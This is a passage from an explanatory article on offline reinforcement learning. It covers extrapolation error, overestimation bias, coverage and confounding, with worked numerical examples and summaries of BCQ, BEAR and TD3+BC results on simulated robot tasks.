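# How the data-collection policy limits what an offline learner can know

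## Learning to act from records someone else made

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a fixed dataset of past decisions made by someone or something else, such as a doctor, a human operator, or an earlier version of the software. The dataset records what that decision-maker did and what happened as a result. The system must learn from this record alone and cannot run experiments to resolve uncertainty. Older papers call the same problem "batch reinforcement learning".

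In reinforcement learning, a program ordinarily learns by repeatedly acting, observing the result and adjusting, which is often too expensive or dangerous. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where nobody would let a half-trained program treat patients, but records of real patients' treatment already exist. However, these records show only the consequences of the actions people took.

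### A driver's logbook

Suppose a delivery driver keeps a logbook. At every junction where she has a choice, she records her location, the time and the parcels still in the van. She also records which road she took, what she earned on that leg after fuel, and where she ended up. The location, time and parcels make up the *state*, s. The road is the *action*, a, and the money is the *reward*, r. The move from s to the next state, s′, is a *transition*. A state and an action taken in it form a *state-action pair*.

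A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. "Take the ring road before nine, otherwise toss a coin" is a policy.

Money later counts for less than money now, and the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, £10 earned one leg from now counts as £9, and £10 earned two legs from now as £8.10. The *Q-value* of a state-action pair, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and then following some policy, so a road that earns nothing itself can have a high Q-value if it leads to large rewards later.

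This assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, plus chance. A problem of that form is called a Markov decision process. The assumption fails if the driver's entries leave out something that affects the next state or the reward.

### The Bellman equation and the Q-learning target

The Q-value of a road depends on the Q-values of the roads that come after it. For a policy π,

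Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ Q^π(s′, a′) ]

where E stands for an average over the states s′ that might come next and the actions a′ that π would choose there. This is the Bellman equation. In words, a road is worth what this leg pays plus the discounted worth of carrying on from wherever it leads. The best possible policy always picks the most valuable action, so for that policy a maximum replaces the average over a′:

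Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Q-learning, a standard algorithm from 1989, turns this equation into a procedure. For each transition in the data it computes a target,

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

and moves its current estimate of Q(s, a) some of the way towards that target. The reward r and the next state s′ come from the logbook. The factor γ discounts the future. Q(s′, a′) is the algorithm's own current estimate, and the maximum runs over every action possible at s′, whether or not the driver ever took it.

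Say the driver left the depot by the ring road, spent £2 on fuel and reached a roundabout. The current estimates there are £10 for Market Street and £6 for Station Road. The target for taking the ring road from the depot is −2 + 0.9 × 10 = £7. If the current estimate for that choice is £5 and the algorithm moves it halfway to the target, the new estimate is £6.

The £10 is an estimate, and the algorithm has used it to improve another estimate. This is called *bootstrapping*. It lets a learner use every leg without waiting to see how the shift ended, but any error in the £10 carries over into the £7, and then into the value of whatever leads to the depot.

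The simplest way to store Q-values is a table with one cell for each state-action pair. Q-learning with a table reaches the correct values if every action keeps appearing in every state. A logbook with missing roads cannot meet that condition. Tables are also impractical when a state is a camera image or a patient's chart, so most current systems use *function approximation*. A neural network takes a description of the state and action and outputs a number, and training adjusts the network until its outputs fit the targets.

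Networks are useful for storing values because they generalise from the state-action pairs in the data to similar ones. But they also output values for pairs that are nothing like the data. In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) point out that a table keeps its default value of zero for an unrecorded action, while a network extrapolates and sometimes gives that action an arbitrarily high value.

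### Two policies and the gap between them

The rule, person or system that chose the recorded actions is the *behaviour policy*, which here is the driver. The policy someone wants to learn or evaluate is the *target policy*. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that the two may differ. The maximum in its target uses the best action at s′, even if the driver took a different one. Most off-policy algorithms keep collecting data as they learn, which an offline learner cannot do.

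The learner can improve on the driver only if its policy differs from the driver's. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions about courses of action other than those in the data. How well the learner can answer them from the data depends on two properties that are easy to confuse.

*Support* is the set of state-action pairs that the behaviour policy takes with more than zero probability, so it depends only on the driver's habits. *Coverage* is how well the data represent the state-action pairs that a given target policy would visit, so it varies by target policy. A logbook of morning drives on the ring road gives very good coverage of a policy that takes the ring road, but none of a policy that drives over the hill. The logbook has no data on the turn onto the hill road or on the villages that road leads to.

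Because coverage is relative, a learner may not need data on everything. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph on the theory, uniform coverage may be unnecessary when the aim is only to find one near-optimal policy rather than to evaluate every policy accurately. But nobody knows in advance which policy that is. If the records show no routes to high reward, the learner may be unable to find any. Levine and colleagues set this problem aside, reasoning that no algorithm can solve it.

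### Absent, rare, and chosen for reasons nobody wrote down

A logbook alone can't show whether an action is missing because the driver never takes it or because she happened not to take it during the recorded shifts. If she never takes the hill road, it is outside the support, and ten more years of her logbooks still wouldn't include it. If she takes it once in a thousand shifts and the book covers two hundred, it is inside the support, and a longer record would probably contain it.

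A rare action leaves little evidence. If takings after a given turn vary with a standard deviation of £6, the average of 400 trips has a standard error of 30 pence, and the average of two trips has one of more than £4. A learner comparing the two averages can easily prefer the turn with two lucky trips. Function approximation makes this worse. Gulcehre and colleagues note that neural networks typically struggle to fit under-represented parts of their data, so the argument about unseen actions also applies to rare ones.

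The problem is hardest to notice when the driver chose a common action for reasons she did not record. Suppose she takes the coast road on days when a colleague phones to say it is clear. The logbook has hundreds of coast-road trips, nearly all of them fast, but no column for phone calls. A policy of taking the coast road every day would look excellent in the logbook but would run into traffic on days when the road is not clear. This is called *confounding*, because an unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome. More logbooks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats hidden confounders as a separate challenge from the mismatch between behaviour and target policies, and notes that most of the offline literature deals only with the mismatch.

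### What acting corrects

Suppose the earlier roundabout has a third exit, the hill road, which the driver never took. Its true value is £3, but the network estimates it at £20.

An online learner, one that can act while it learns, takes the hill road because that road has the highest estimate, £20. The trip goes badly, so the learner adds the result to its data and lowers the estimate. After a few more trips, Market Street has the highest estimate again. The learner tries the actions it overrates, and so collects the observations that show it has overrated them. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this "corrective feedback" and define it on a one-step problem, where a choice brings a reward and nothing follows.

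For an offline learner, the maximum also selects the hill road, but no trip follows, so the £20 estimate stays uncorrected. The estimate then raises the target for the ring road from £7 to £16. However long training continues, it produces no observations of the hill road, and the estimate is first tested after deployment, when a van takes that road.

A learner that always takes the road it rates highest will discover when it has overrated a road, but it never goes back to one it underrates. This is why online learners usually mix in some random choices. Picking the highest rating also favors roads that are overrated. An offline learner still picks the highest rating, but it can't correct the error by taking the road.

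Acting gives a learner the chance to correct its errors, but Kumar and colleagues point out that even an online learner may fail to do so when it uses bootstrapping and function approximation. Their example is a branching tree of seven states with two actions at each, where only the tips give rewards. The learner passes through the trunk on every attempt but reaches any given tip much less often, so the values at the tips stay wrong for longer, and each visit to the trunk copies those wrong values back towards the trunk. They also prove that for one family of such problems, the number of updates Q-learning needs grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. The problem they analyse persists even when every transition is available. Their remedy is to weight some transitions more heavily than others, which can't help with an action that has no transitions in the data.

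Offline Q-learning can still work despite these problems. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, which learned effective robotic grasping from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice on the robots improved it considerably.

### Copying the driver instead

A simpler way to use a logbook is to copy what the driver did. *Imitation learning*, in its basic form of behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the recorded action from the state. It needs no rewards or Q-values, so it never has to estimate the value of taking the hill road.

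An imitator can also go wrong in unfamiliar states. Suppose it learned from perfect directions and errs at a fraction ε of junctions like those in the book. One wrong turn can put the van on streets the driver never logged, where the error rate ε no longer applies, and it may stay lost for the rest of the shift. The best general bound on mistakes over a shift of H junctions, which Levine and colleagues take from earlier work on imitation, therefore grows as H²ε rather than Hε. With a hundred junctions and an error rate of 1 per cent, that means a hundred mistakes in the worst case instead of about one. The bound falls back to roughly Hε if someone can supply correct directions for the places the imitator itself ends up in, but that requires collecting new data.

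The larger limitation is that imitation favours what the driver did often, and a mediocre driver often does things that do not pay. According to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), imitation largely prevents the mismatch between data and policy but often cannot surpass the behaviour policy, which makes it a poor choice when the data come from non-experts. An offline learner also has the rewards. If the driver had a good morning on Tuesday and a good afternoon on Friday, and both routes passed through the same roundabout, bootstrapping can join them into a new shift made up entirely of roads she drove.

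Gulcehre and colleagues built a method between the two. During training, it replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with the value of the action the driver actually took next, so it learns the value of her own policy and never uses estimates for unrecorded roads. It applies the maximum just once, at deployment, by choosing the highest-valued action. The maximum allows gains over copying but also exposes the method to error, because even a single use relies on the network's values for actions outside the data. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that ranks recorded actions from successful episodes above the rest.

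### The cases

The first of the ten cases below is small enough to check by hand. The second shows the error in a neural network, using a simulated hopping robot because researchers can measure a policy's actual return on that task. The third isolates the effect of choosing one's own actions by comparing two game-playing agents that train on identical data, only one of which chooses the actions. Researchers then use benchmark datasets to compare methods that are cautious about unseen actions, and the case on learned simulators extends the problem from values to predictions of what happens next. In the work on deliberate exploration, researchers change the data instead of the algorithm. Constructed problems from the theory literature show how much coverage a learner needs before any method can succeed. Two cases come from hospitals, where nobody can simply try out a policy to check its estimated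 value: the AI Clinician, a program that recommends sepsis treatment, and a set of treatment policies that stay close to what doctors already do. Language models tuned on fixed preference data come last, because there an action is a whole passage of text and any dataset contains only a tiny share of the possible ones.

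## A worked example of an action the records never show

A problem with two decisions and four actions is enough to show how an offline learner goes wrong. At the start, the action "safe" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while "go" gives 0 and leads to a second state, M. At M, "slow" gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. "Fast" also ends the episode, but the behaviour policy never takes it, so the data contain no record of its reward, which is 10 in world A and −10 in world B. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

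The behaviour policy picks safe or go with equal probability and always picks slow at M. On average it earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.4. In both world A and world B, half of its episodes are "safe, 1" and the other half are "go, 0, slow, 2". Any dataset, whatever its size, is therefore equally likely in both worlds.

### What one guess does

The Q-learning target for go requires a value for fast. Suppose the table contains a guess of 5 for it. The target is then 0 + 0.9 × max(2, 5) = 4.5. Safe is worth only 1, so the greedy policy, which takes the highest-valued action in each state, goes to M and takes fast. It earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 in world A and −9 in world B.

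The guess affects the policy only through whether it is above or below 2. If the cell had started at 0, the learner would have chosen slow, which is right in world B and wrong in world A. The data give no reason to prefer either starting value.

If the maximum instead runs only over actions that appear in the data, go is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than safe. The policy of choosing go and then slow actually earns 1.8 in both worlds. The behaviour policy earns 0.4 less because it spends half its episodes on safe.

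### The limit on any learner

In world A the cautious policy earns 1.8, while the best policy would earn 9. A policy's *regret* is the difference between what it earns in a world and what the best policy for that world would earn, so the cautious policy's regret here is 7.2. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, calls a policy "minimax optimal" if its largest regret across a set of possible worlds is as small as possible.

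Consider policies that always go and then take fast with probability p.

- In world A such a policy earns 1.8 + 7.2p, so its regret is 7.2(1 − p).
- In world B it earns 1.8 − 10.8p, so its regret is 10.8p.

Raising p lowers the first regret and raises the second. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 0.4, where both equal 4.32. Taking safe some of the time doesn't help, because replacing safe with "go, then slow" gains 0.8 in either world.

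| Policy | Earns in A | Earns in B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 1.4 | 1.4 | 7.6 |
| Go, then slow | 1.8 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Go, then fast | 9 | −9 | 10.8 |
| Go, then fast with probability 0.4 | 4.68 | −2.52 | 4.32 |

No algorithm can guarantee a regret below 4.32 in both worlds. The distribution of datasets is the same in both, so an algorithm's average p is also the same. The weighted average of the regrets, with weight 0.6 on world A and 0.4 on world B, is 4.32(1 − p) + 4.32p, which is 4.32 for every p. A weighted average of two numbers can't exceed the larger of them, so at least one regret is 4.32 or more. This holds for a dataset of any size, but a single trial of fast would show which world it is.

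Economists study the same problem as a choice between a familiar treatment and an untested one. Manski's *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (2005) considers a known option worth α and an unknown one worth either β₀ or β₁, and derives a minimax-regret share of (β₁ − α)/(β₁ − β₀) for the unknown option. With α = 2, β₀ = −10 and β₁ = 10, the share is 8/20 = 0.4. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) studies a broader class of such choices, where even unlimited data may not reveal the better option. It proves that in this class, any decision rule that does better than another in some possible world does worse in a different one.

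Taking fast 40 per cent of the time loses 2.52 on average in world B, where the behaviour policy earns 1.4, so a hospital could reasonably refuse the gamble. The best choice under the *maximin* criterion, which maximises worst-case earnings, is slow. Manski calls maximin "ultra-conservative", and Montiel Olea and colleagues show that in their setting it keeps the status quo regardless of the data. Slow is also the minimax-regret choice if the policy may not randomise. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives the rule for that case, which is to adopt the new option only if its largest possible gain exceeds its largest possible loss. Here the largest possible gain is 8 and the largest possible loss is 12, so fast is not adopted.

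All of these answers depend on the range of payments someone considers possible, which has to come from outside the dataset. If fast might pay 100 or −100, the smallest achievable worst-case regret rises from 4.32 to about 45.

### The problem the learner actually solves

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) give the general account in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, where they coin the term "extrapolation error". They begin with Q-values stored in a table and ask what Q-learning converges to when it can only replay a fixed batch of transitions.

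The learner converges to the correct solution of a different decision problem, one constructed from the batch. This problem has the same states and actions as the real one. The probability of moving from s to s′ after action a is the fraction of recorded trials of a in s that led to s′. If the batch has no trial of a in s, the action always leads to an extra final state, with a reward equal to the table's initial value for that pair. In the two-world example, fast gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode in the constructed problem, so the learner's value of 4.5 for go is exactly right for that problem.

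Fujimoto and colleagues then define the error ε(s, a) as the true value of a pair under a policy π minus its value in the batch-implied problem. It obeys a recursion much like the Bellman equation:

ε(s, a) = Σ [p(s′) − p_B(s′)] · [r + γ V_B(s′)] + γ Σ p(s′) ε(s′)

Both sums run over possible next states s′. The real probability of reaching s′ is p(s′), and p_B(s′) is the probability estimated from the batch. V_B(s′) is the value of following π from s′ in the batch-implied problem, and ε(s′) is the average error of the actions π would take there. The first term is the error at this step from using the batch's transition probabilities instead of the real ones, and the second is the error carried back from later steps.

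Under the greedy policy in world B, fast at M leads to a payment of −10, but in the batch-implied problem it leads to a payment of 5. The first term is therefore −10 − 5 = −15. No further steps follow, so the second term is zero and ε = −15. For go, the batch has the correct transition, so the first term is zero. The second term is 0.9 × (−15) = −13.5, which is the gap between the estimate of 4.5 and the true value of −9. This error would remain even if the learner had a million accurate records of go.

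These contributions add up over a longer path. *Interpretable performance analysis towards offline reinforcement learning* (2021) unrolls the recursion into a bound that sums the transition errors at successive steps, discounted by γ per step, and multiplies the sum by R_max/(1 − γ), the largest possible discounted total when each reward is at most R_max. At γ = 0.99, that multiplier is 100 times R_max.

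The recursion also shows when the error is zero. Fujimoto and colleagues call a policy *batch-constrained* if every state-action pair it would visit appears in the batch. They prove that in a deterministic problem, where an action in a state always has the same result, the batch gives a policy's exact value for every possible reward function if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. One record of each pair is enough because repeating the action would give the same result. The theorem covers every possible reward function because a guess can be right by luck for a particular one, as a guess of 10 for fast would be in world A.

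Fujimoto and colleagues show that a batch-constrained policy exists if the batch contains the start state and is *coherent*, meaning that any state a recorded transition leads to either ends the episode or has a recorded action of its own. Complete episodes always satisfy this. A log that broke off on arrival at M would not, and the learner would then have to guess the value of slow as well. For deterministic problems with a coherent batch, they prove that Q-learning restricted to recorded actions finds the best batch-constrained policy, which is at least as good as the behaviour policy from any state in the batch. The 1.8 above is an example. BCQ is their neural-network version of this rule.

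Fujimoto and colleagues also show that a learner can choose badly even when its data contain only optimal behaviour. Their second example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Taking a₁ in s₀ gives a reward of 1, and every other choice gives 0. The batch holds one optimal cycle, in which a₁ leads from s₀ to s₁ and a₀ leads back. The learner uses a kernel method, which values an action in a state by averaging the recorded results of the same action in similar states. Because the batch has only one record of each action, each action gets the same value in both states. At γ = 0.9, a₁ is valued at 5.26 and a₀ at 4.74, which are correct for the state-action pairs in the batch. But the learner also assigns 5.26 to a₁ in s₁, a pair that is not in the batch and gives no reward. It therefore chooses a₁ in both states, although a₀ is optimal in s₁.

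### Actions taken only a few times

Now suppose the behaviour policy takes fast on 1 per cent of its visits to M. The chance that 100 visits contain no trial of fast is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and in that case the learner has to guess again.

A few trials can be worse than none if the outcome is partly random. If the example is changed so that fast gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, its average reward is −5.5, far below the 2 from slow. After 300 visits to M, the batch contains about three trials of fast, and the chance that none of them had the bad outcome is 0.9³, or about 0.73. In that case, the estimated transition probability for the loss is zero, so fast appears to give 5 every time.

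Restricting the learner to recorded actions doesn't help here, because fast is now one of them. The exactness theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires a deterministic problem. For stochastic problems, Fujimoto and colleagues require the estimated transition probabilities to match the true ones wherever the policy goes, which may take infinitely many samples. Even a 95 per cent chance of seeing the loss once requires 29 trials of fast, or about 2,900 visits to M at the rate the behaviour policy chooses fast. The theory literature has general bounds on how much data is enough.

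A network also fits rare pairs poorly, partly because the usual training loss counts every record equally. Giving more weight to the records that matter for the target policy can help with rare pairs. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that this doesn't help with pairs missing from the data, and *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) repeats the point.

### Why a maximum favours overestimates

The estimate for fast from three trials is correct on average. It is 5 in 73 per cent of datasets and −30 or lower in the others, and it averages −5.5 across all possible datasets, which is the true value. But the value the learner gives to M is too high on average. M gets 5 when the estimate for fast is 5, and 2 when the estimate is low, because the learner then ignores fast. The average is about 4.2, more than double the true 2.

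Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this effect in Q-learning. Even when the errors in the value estimates average zero, taking the maximum biases the target upward, because it tends to select an action whose error is positive. For n equally good actions with independent errors distributed uniformly between −e and e, they calculated that the target is too high by γe(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which grows with the number of actions.

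The largest of ten normally distributed errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero. If M had ten exits, each truly worth 2, and the learner's estimates of them had a standard deviation of 1, the learner would value M at 3.54 on average.

That figure assumes that the ten actions have equal true values and that their errors are independent and equally large. Unequal values shrink it. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the overestimate for a choice among three options as 0.85 standard deviations when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of one because of a faulty simulation. Dropping independence weakens the effect but does not remove it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves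 that for m equally good actions whose errors sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, that is a third of a standard deviation.

Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states. Suppose that every state offers ten equally good actions, that each target is computed with new, independent errors of the same size, and that the episode never ends. The accumulated bias b then satisfies b = γ(b + 1.54), so b = 1.54γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that is about 152 standard deviations. With only ten choices left, it is about 15. These assumptions are harsh, since real actions differ in value and more data usually shrinks the errors, but the direction of the bias doesn't depend on them. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) shows that if the initial errors average zero, the expected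 error is never negative afterwards.

As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, a bias of 152 would be harmless if every action had it, because the ranking of actions would stay the same. Offline, the bias is uneven because the errors tend to be largest for the actions with the fewest records. Their remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it, so an overestimate in the first doesn't inflate the value. This corrects for noise around the true value, but in the two-world example both sets would hold a guess for fast, and nothing in the data would move either guess towards −10.

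Thrun and Schwartz saw the consequences in a simulated robot that chose among five actions to get past an obstacle and reach a goal. With their best-performing function approximator, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. With a weaker one, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest final reward was 1. A researcher can spot an error like that without running the policy, because no sequence of rewards could add up to such a value. The guess of 5 for fast can't be caught this way, because it is well within the range of rewards that fast might produce.

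## A simulated hopping robot trained without new experience

Hopper is a standard test problem in which a program controls a simulated one-legged robot. At each time step the program reads the positions and speeds of the robot's parts and sets three motor torques, each between −1 and 1. The program earns reward for moving forward and staying upright, and the episode ends if the robot falls. In 2018 Fujimoto and colleagues trained programs on fixed records of Hopper runs and coined the term "extrapolation error" to explain the failures they saw.

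A torque can take any value in its range, so a learner can't list every action and pick the one with the highest Q-value. The algorithm they tested, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), uses two networks instead. The *critic* estimates Q(s, a). The *actor* takes a state and outputs an action, and training adjusts it in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. The actor's choice then replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target:

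r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action the actor outputs at the next state. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the data contain anything like π(s′).

### Three datasets

The first dataset, "final buffer", came from a DDPG agent trained in the ordinary way for a million steps. Fujimoto and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise, N(0, 0.5), to the agent's actions so that it would try many different ones, and they saved every transition. They then trained a second agent, with new random weights, on the complete record.

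In the "concurrent" experiment, two agents trained side by side for a million steps. Only the first acted, with weaker noise of N(0, 0.1), and both learned from the same growing record.

In the "imitation" experiment, the researchers trained 15 agents and kept the best five as experts. A new agent then learned from a million transitions recorded by an expert.

They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Every 5,000 steps they measured the learner's average reward over ten episodes without noise.

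On all three datasets, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. In the concurrent experiment, the gap appeared in every trial, although both agents ran the same algorithm on the same transitions. The offline agent's value estimates were unstable or grew without limit, while the data-collecting agent's estimates stayed stable. Even the final buffer, which Fujimoto and colleagues had designed for broad coverage, led to unstable value estimates.

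They concluded that a difference between the two agents' initial policies is enough to cause the concurrent gap. The experiment shows that it matters whether an agent chooses its own actions, but it can't show how much of the damage comes from bootstrapping. Later work on game-playing agents addresses that question.

### Why expert data also failed

The offline agent did not learn to hop from a million transitions of good hopping. Experts rarely make bad moves, so their records contain little evidence of how much a bad move hurts performance.

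Suppose the experts always apply a torque between 0.4 and 0.6 in a certain posture, and the true value of doing so is about 100. The critic's estimates are accurate in this range but rise slightly, from 99 at 0.4 to 101 at 0.6. If this slope continues beyond the data, the estimate at 1.0 is 105, although a torque of 1.0 would make the robot fall. The actor moves to 1.0 because the estimate is higher there. The target for the previous time step now contains 105 instead of 100, which raises the estimates there, and later updates build on the higher values. Fujimoto and colleagues saw this pattern on the expert data. The agent soon moved to actions the experts would not take, and its value estimates rapidly diverged.

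*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2019) found the same failure with a different algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. The policy trained on expert data had negative actual returns, but its predicted values were so large that the paper had to plot them on a logarithmic scale. Adding more expert data did not help.

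Data from a policy that acts completely at random often caused less trouble, because they include bad actions as well as good ones and so give the critic evidence against the bad ones. DDPG learned two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 random steps. But random torques rarely take a more complex robot into the states its task requires, so a random dataset usually lacks examples of sustained hopping.

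Fujimoto and colleagues trace extrapolation error to three sources:

- **Absent data.** If the data contain nothing close to the actor's chosen action, as with the torque of 1.0, its estimated value can be arbitrarily wrong.
- **Biased transition estimates.** Finite data give the wrong probabilities for random outcomes, as with the unseen loss of 100 in the worked example. This probably matters little in Hopper, where the simulator always produces the same result from the same state and action.
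- **Mismatched training.** The critic fits the commonest pairs in the data best, even if the learned policy seldom visits them.

### How BCQ chooses an action

The exactness theorem in the worked example shows that restricting tabular Q-learning to recorded actions removes the error in deterministic problems. With continuous torques, the same state almost never occurs twice, so a learner must judge which actions are similar to those in the data. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) does this in five steps.

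1. **Model the recorded actions.** BCQ trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder turns a recorded state and action into a distribution over a short list of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the action from the state and a sample of those numbers. Given a new state and random numbers, the decoder then produces actions like those in the data. BCQ clips the random numbers to between −0.5 and 0.5 to avoid unusual outputs.
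2. **Sample candidates.** At the next state, BCQ draws n = 10 actions from this model.
3. **Adjust them slightly.** Another network shifts each candidate by at most Φ in each torque, towards a higher estimated value. This gives access to nearby actions without a huge number of samples.
4. **Value them cautiously.** Two Q-networks value each candidate. BCQ combines the two estimates as λ times the lower one plus (1 − λ) times the higher one, with λ = 0.75. The best combined value goes into the training target.
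5. **Act.** When the robot runs, BCQ again draws ten candidates, adjusts them, and takes the one that the first Q-network values most.

The weighted minimum in step 4 lowers a candidate's score when the two networks disagree about its value. Suppose they value one candidate at 10 and 20, and another at 14 and 14. A plain average would rank the first higher, at 15 against 14. BCQ scores the first at 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 12.5, so the second ranks higher.

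Disagreement between networks can't replace the model of recorded actions, because the networks can all give the same wrong value. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this replacement on the Hopper expert data by training a policy to choose the actions on which an ensemble of 4 or 10 Q-networks disagreed least. The value estimates became stable, but the policy strayed from the experts' actions and performed worse than BCQ.

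The settings n and Φ determine whether BCQ behaves more like imitation or Q-learning. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, it takes a single sample from its model of the data, which amounts to behavioural cloning. As n approaches infinity and Φ covers the whole range of torques, BCQ can choose any action and approaches ordinary Q-learning. On the expert data, raising Φ lowered the robot's performance and made the value estimates less stable.

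### What BCQ achieved

BCQ matched or outperformed the behaviour policy on all three datasets with the same settings, and its value estimates were stable. DDPG and a version of Q-learning that divides each torque into ten levels did not achieve this. Plain behavioural cloning did best on the expert data, where there was little to gain beyond copying.

A fourth dataset, "imperfect demonstrations", had only 100,000 transitions and tested whether BCQ could improve on a flawed demonstrator. An expert chose the actions, but a random action replaced the expert's choice 30 per cent of the time, and the remaining actions had Gaussian noise of N(0, 0.3). Behavioural cloning did poorly because it copied the mistakes along with the good actions. The unconstrained learners also did poorly. BCQ strongly outperformed the noisy demonstrator because the good actions were common enough for its model to generate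 them, and it could use the rewards to distinguish them from the random ones.

### An action taken 5 per cent of the time

That task suits BCQ because the demonstrator usually does the right thing. A constraint can do harm when good actions are rare. Suppose a state has a good action with a reward of 10 and an ordinary one with a reward of 1, and the behaviour policy takes the good action 5 per cent of the time. Its average reward is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45. A few hundred records would contain enough trials of both actions for a learner to tell which is better without guessing.

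A constraint on frequencies requires the learned policy to choose each action about as often as the behaviour policy did. A common measure of the difference is the *KL divergence*, which is zero for identical distributions. A policy that always takes the good action has a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3, from the behaviour policy. If the limit is 0.1, the learned policy can take the good action only about 17 per cent of the time. A support constraint instead allows any action whose probability under the behaviour policy exceeds a threshold, with no limit on how often the learned policy takes it.

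| Rule | Share of good action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the behaviour policy | 5% | 1.45 |
| Keep the KL divergence at or below 0.1 | 17% | 2.6 |
| Take the best of 10 samples from the behaviour policy | 40% | 4.6 |
| Take the best action with probability above 1% | 100% | 10 |

The third rule is BCQ without the adjustment step. The chance that ten samples include the good action is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If a task requires such an action at five successive steps, ten samples per step will include it at all five in only about 1 per cent of attempts.

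This helps explain why researchers classify BCQ differently. Kumar and colleagues say it implicitly keeps the learned distribution close to the behaviour policy's. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a support method. BCQ would be a support method with unlimited samples, but with ten, an action's frequency still affects the chance of choosing it. *Value Flows* (2025), which also picks the highest-valued of several samples from a cloned policy, describes the procedure as an implicit KL constraint.

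Mao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much a learned policy can improve on the behaviour policy under a frequency constraint. If the KL divergence is at most 2ε, the learned policy can earn at most 2R_max√ε/(1 − γ)² more than the behaviour policy, where R_max is the largest possible reward. In the one-step example, a KL limit of 0.1 gives a ceiling of about 5.9, well below the 10 that is available. For long tasks, the bound is too loose to be of much use. At γ = 0.99, it exceeds the largest possible total reward unless the two policies are nearly identical.

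### BEAR and the matching of support

Kumar and colleagues designed their method, BEAR, to limit which actions the learned policy can take, not how often it takes them. In their analysis, allowing more policies makes it more likely that a good one is available, but also lets the learner choose state-action pairs that the data cover poorly. Setting a minimum probability that an action must have under the data-collection policy controls both effects.

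BEAR trains an actor to maximise the lowest estimate from several Q-networks while limiting the distance between the actor's actions and samples from a model of the behaviour policy. It limits this distance to 0.05, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity within each of the two sets of actions with the average similarity between them.

With many samples, MMD would also detect differences in frequency, so Kumar and colleagues use only about four or five. In simulations with ten or fewer samples, they found that a bell-shaped distribution was slightly closer by this measure to a uniform distribution over the same range than to itself. With so few samples, MMD is not very sensitive to differences in frequency, but it is still high for an actor whose actions lie far outside the range.

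The BEAR experiments used datasets of a million transitions, collected by random, partly trained and near-optimal policies. On the partly trained, or "medium", data, BEAR consistently outperformed BCQ, which often performed about as well as behavioural cloning. BCQ did well on near-optimal data and badly on random data, while BEAR learned from both. Replacing MMD with a KL constraint usually made results on medium data worse, although the KL version learned well in HalfCheetah. In Hopper, its Q-values often diverged. Careful tuning stabilised the KL version, but BEAR still did better in the two environments compared.

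These results favour matching support, which BEAR only approximates. In the 5 per cent example, four samples from the behaviour policy contain no good action 81 per cent of the time. When that happens, and the good action is far from the ordinary one, MMD would count it as a large departure from the data. The approximation therefore suits a broad spread of actions better than a rare action far from the others. Kumar and colleagues also report that performance sometimes fell during long training runs, and an offline learner has no test scores to help decide when to stop.

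### TD3+BC and a penalty for leaving the data

BCQ and BEAR both need a separate model of the behaviour policy. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did without one. They took TD3, a successor to DDPG, and added an imitation penalty to the actor's training. Their method, TD3+BC, trains the actor to maximise the average over the dataset of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

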